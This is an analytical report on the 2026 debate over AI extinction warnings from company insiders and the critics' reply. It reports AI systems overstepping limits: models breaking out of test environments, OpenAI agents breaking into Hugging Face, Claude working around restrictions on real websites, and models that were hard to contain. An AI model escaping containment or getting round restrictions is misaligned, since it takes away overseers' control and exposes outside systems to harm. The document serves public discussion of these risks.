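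Both camps also have reasons to limit concentrated power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and restricting the assets that AI systems can own. Many critics of the industry would agree, even those who have never worried about extinction. Within safety research, however, fear of a decisive catastrophe can lead to the opposite policy. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for that danger, like the system that limits nuclear weapons, and a network of separate regulators for accumulative risk. She thinks governments can combine the two. But a government or company with the only licence to run advanced AI would be the kind of institution that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it would need other people least. Breaking up a leading laboratory would spread power, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, extra competitors usually make disaster more likely.

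Kasirzadeh wants research on accumulating social harms to receive as much attention as research on superintelligence, but unless the total budget grows, some projects on superintelligence will lose funding. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not cover funding. Some projects serve both purposes. Kasirzadeh points out that work on explaining biased decisions led towards methods for inspecting the inside of advanced models. Other projects serve only one. For example, a better estimate of AI's share of the economy won't help researchers find out whether a model deceives its testers.

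The hardest conflict is between secrecy and openness. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, the researcher Rishi Bommasani argued at the Stanford workshop that the public needs to see much more of how companies develop AI before it can intervene at the right points. Someone who fears a catastrophe may want some facts kept secret. If a company finds that its model can help to design a pathogen, publishing the full test would let outsiders check the result, but it could also show someone how to repeat it. Similarly, releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone study the model for bias or remove its safeguards.

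Governments could let approved auditors see information withheld from the public. That would keep dangerous details secret, but the people affected would have to trust experts they did not choose. Companies and officials can also misuse security claims, as the NAACP would say the Justice Department did when it defended the turbines in Southaven. A better rule would require companies to publish by default and let them withhold a particular detail only if they convinced an independent judge that it would help an attacker. Under that rule, xAI could keep Grok's weights secret but would have to publish its turbines' emissions.

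## The warnings from AI companies in September 2026 and the critics' reply

In September 2026, some AI company staff, who see their company's most advanced models before anyone else does, warned that the technology could kill everyone. Their chief executives then gave the same warning. Critics replied within a week that such warnings were convenient for the companies. The critics had said much the same in 2023, but there was now better evidence to test the claim, because AI had become far more capable and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

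### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, before the warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

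On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He thought this because researchers who see the dangers keep working, believing that a rival will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

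The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years above 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, his post had 6.1 million views.

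Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a statement on AI risks. By September 14 he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down, as Lennard (2026) reports in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

### The critics' arguments

Natasha Lennard, who writes for The Intercept, argues that whether or not the executives believe what they say, talk of extinction gives them a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with the damage AI is already known to cause. She also finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

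If the executives hoped to weaken opposition to data centres, they failed. In November, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) described data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the midterm elections and listed places from San Francisco to Thailand that had halted construction. Lichtenberg suspects that the opposition instead helped Coxon find an audience. Most Americans had turned against data centres by the spring, so many of the people Coxon reached already distrusted the industry, an advantage Leike did not have. Lichtenberg adds that a belief can spread mainly because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true, so Coxon's 100 million views are no evidence that he is right.

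The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), published in The New World, he complains that Hubinger's estimate seems "plucked out of thin air". An unexplained number does give readers little to check. *AI Survival Stories* offers a model with four safeguards, and giving each a 56% chance of failing would produce an estimate of 10%. An interviewer could therefore have asked Hubinger which safeguard he trusts least. But Ball also makes an unexplained estimate when he calls the danger a fantasy.

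Ball's next objection concerns responsibility. Journalists reported that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet, and could have switched them off at any time. This makes the incident weaker evidence that people could not stop a dangerous AI. But OpenAI's responsibility for the incident doesn't make its agents less dangerous, and the company's inattention is a reason to worry about what it builds next.

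In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 7), Ball says the real answer to the warnings concerns "the framing", not the probabilities. He thinks the industry has persuaded people that only its own geniuses can understand AI and that nobody can stop technical progress. This framing matters because people who think of AI as a force of nature will not look for someone to hold liable. But if the risk of extinction is one in ten, changing the way people talk about AI will not reduce it.

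Ball quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, who says that stories of AI doom get attention because they tap into primal fears. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, suggests nearly the opposite, drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people can build things whose effects they cannot imagine. Human extinction is harder to picture than a cure for cancer. Coxon's audience supports Devlin's view. Trippenbach and colleagues' experiment supports Mudd's, since messages about existential risk did least to make people want to act. Both may be right, because people will click on a story even if it doesn't change what they do.

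Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, who in 2023 had dismissed such warnings as science fiction, returned to the subject on October 20. According to Oxford University's summary of their *Expert Comment* (2026), they argue that the public "funds and fuels" AI and should demand more than promises of economic growth. This argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, but it is stronger if AI is, because everyone would then bear a risk of death while Anthropic's seven co-founders alone share about $200 billion, according to Gerut's *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026).

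### Do extinction warnings serve the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix describe the fear of AI as an unusual moral panic. In a classic moral panic, politicians and newspapers stir up fear of outsiders, whereas here companies stir up fear of their own products. If they do so because it pays, three things should happen:

- Investors should pay more for AI companies, because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful.
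- Lawmakers should propose licences and compliance rules that established companies can afford and small rivals cannot.
- Journalists and politicians should defer to people inside the companies.

The socialist writer Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the warnings attract investors. But AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings, as Lennard acknowledges. Anthropic went public in November. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, and its shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, 7% above the offer price, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The offering shows that warnings of extinction did not scare investors away, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted them, because investors could also see how many people were using the company's products.

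This example uses invented numbers to show when a warning would raise a company's value. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 20% chance of being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so she values it at $200 billion. An extinction warning convinces her that the technology is more powerful than she thought, and she raises the chance to 25%, which brings her valuation to $250 billion. But if she also sees a 30% chance that the government will respond by banning the company's main product, her valuation falls to $175 billion. The warning raises the company's value only if she puts the chance of a ban below 20%.

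Doom talk is therefore a good sales pitch only if investors expect governments to do little. Geoff Mulgan made a related charge in August, before Coxon resigned. In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), he accuses Silicon Valley of talking endlessly about AI risk while blocking anyone from acting on it. This version of the corporate-interest claim is more convincing, and lobbying records could test it by showing whether companies that ask for regulation in public oppose every bill in private.

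The evidence on regulation is mixed. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the warnings fearmongering that helps companies get favourable rules. Luccioni and LaCroix say more cautiously that licences and limits on computing power may favour the leading companies, depending on their design. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

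| Proposal | Main feature | Does it suit the leading companies? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Possibly, since newcomers may not be able to afford the process |
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Fairly well, though the government could still block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to others | Not obviously |

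If approval cost $100 million per model, Anthropic could pay it with less than a thousandth of the money it has just raised, while the same fee might take all of a start-up's money. But none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so the companies would still face those. According to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime. The ban would forbid what Coxon says both companies are racing to build. A temporary pause might suit them better if they could keep selling their existing models without competitors catching up.

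On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers are in effect taking a version of the critics' claim about power to court. A joint slowdown could benefit the companies, because each could spend less on the race without falling behind. But Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026), and bills that large require fast revenue growth. The lawsuit also makes it riskier for executives to call for caution.

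The critics are most clearly right about deference. Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger, and told the BBC that anyone who ignored the experts would be a "moron". Ball found that interviewers rarely asked Coxon or Hubinger for their reasoning. Phillips replies that many people outside the industry have warned about AI too. One of his examples is Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, but Bailey was worried about banks, not extinction. Coxon also doesn't fit the critics' argument well, since he said that insiders should not decide alone.

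According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave about two months before the company went public. That is good evidence that he is sincere, though people have made larger sacrifices for false beliefs. Hubinger kept his job, but saying publicly that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence is a poor way to promote it. Seymour's claim that AI risk is "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game is therefore weaker than Lennard's claim that the warnings are convenient whether or not anyone believes them.

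### Which criticisms need AI to be weak

Some critics doubt that AI could ever be so dangerous. The campaigner Ioan Marc Jones (2026) writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. He overlooks the coding agents that already help engineers build the next generation of models, although people still direct that work. According to Phillips, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that AI is little more than elaborate autocomplete.

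That description no longer fits. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

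These proofs support step 1 of the standard argument, that AI will surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, but they are not evidence about an AI system's aims. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, whereas nobody has a similar test for whether a system will behave well once it has power.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is more relevant to the question of AI systems' aims. On October 9 the company reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ignoring a barrier in order to finish a task is a small-scale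 example of the behavior that safety researchers worry about. But the report does not show that Claude was seeking power, and the company could still cut off its access.

In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had observed that the companies often warn about progress that the public and the government cannot yet see. This may explain why insiders are more frightened than most people, but it also means that outsiders have to take their word for it. Calling a model too dangerous to release can be an admission of risk or a boast about its power, and independent inspectors with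 access to the models could best judge which.

The magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked how AI would kill everyone. People who fear extinction often answer that a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the champion will make. This is a fair reply about capability, but it assumes that the AI already opposes us, which has to be established first by an argument about the AI's aims.

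Some critics' arguments depend on AI being limited, while others would hold even if AI were very powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix make both kinds. Their term "moral panic" means a fear far greater than the actual harm, so it fits only if the danger is small. Some of their evidence for AI's limits is also out of date, such as a study in which coding tools from early 2025 slowed developers down by 19%. But their objection to calling AI agents "rogue" applies however capable the agents were. They argue that the word made OpenAI's security failure look like a quirk of the machine, when ordinary law on cybersecurity and product safety could deal with it.

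In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. Better AI weakens this argument, but a system that can prove theorems may still confidently give a doctor a wrong answer.

| Critic | Main argument | What happens to it if AI is very powerful |
|---|---|---|
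| Jones | AI is not improving itself | It fails |
| Marcetic | People trust AI too much because companies exaggerate | It gets weaker |
| Luccioni and LaCroix | The fear is a moral panic | It gets weaker, but their point about liability survives |
| Lennard | Doom talk is a convenient way to avoid known harms | It survives |
| Ball | Companies are responsible for what their systems do | It survives |
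| Mittelstadt and Wachter | The public should get more in return | It gets stronger |
| Mulgan | Private companies are unlikely to be the best guides for a transformative technology | It gets stronger |

### Garrison Lovely and the reformers

Several writers accepted that AI was dangerous but still distrusted the companies. Futrelle (2026), in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised taking Anthropic's warning seriously, but not using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

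The journalist Garrison Lovely has developed this position furthest. "Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?", Jacobin's review of his book *Obsolete*, appeared on the day Coxon resigned. Lovely divides the debate into worriers, accelerationists and critics, and adds a fourth group, the reformers, to which he belongs. Reformers think AI's present harms and possible catastrophes are "symptoms of the same underlying dynamics", namely competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. He sees these dynamics behind both the chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves and the security risks of AGI.

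OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Lovely takes this literally and describes AGI as an "Obsoleting Machine" that produces labour itself instead of goods or services, so that the owners of capital no longer depend on workers. This is close to the fear behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it gives people who doubt the extinction argument another reason to oppose the companies, based on OpenAI's published goal rather than a guess about hidden motives.

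Lovely's argument gets stronger as AI improves, and it fits Coxon's account of researchers who see the danger but carry on because of their rivals. But harms with a common cause may still need different remedies. A public laboratory with no shareholders or competitors could still build a system with the wrong aims, because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. Remedies for his three causes can also conflict, since breaking up the leading laboratories would spread power but increase competition. Reformers could most easily start with accountability, since inspections and liability can apply regardless of how many companies there are.

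Lovely wrote in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* (2024) that the quarrel over extinction and present harms hides a more meaningful divide between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. Hubinger is hard to place on either side because he is trying to make AI safe at a company that needs AI to be profitable.
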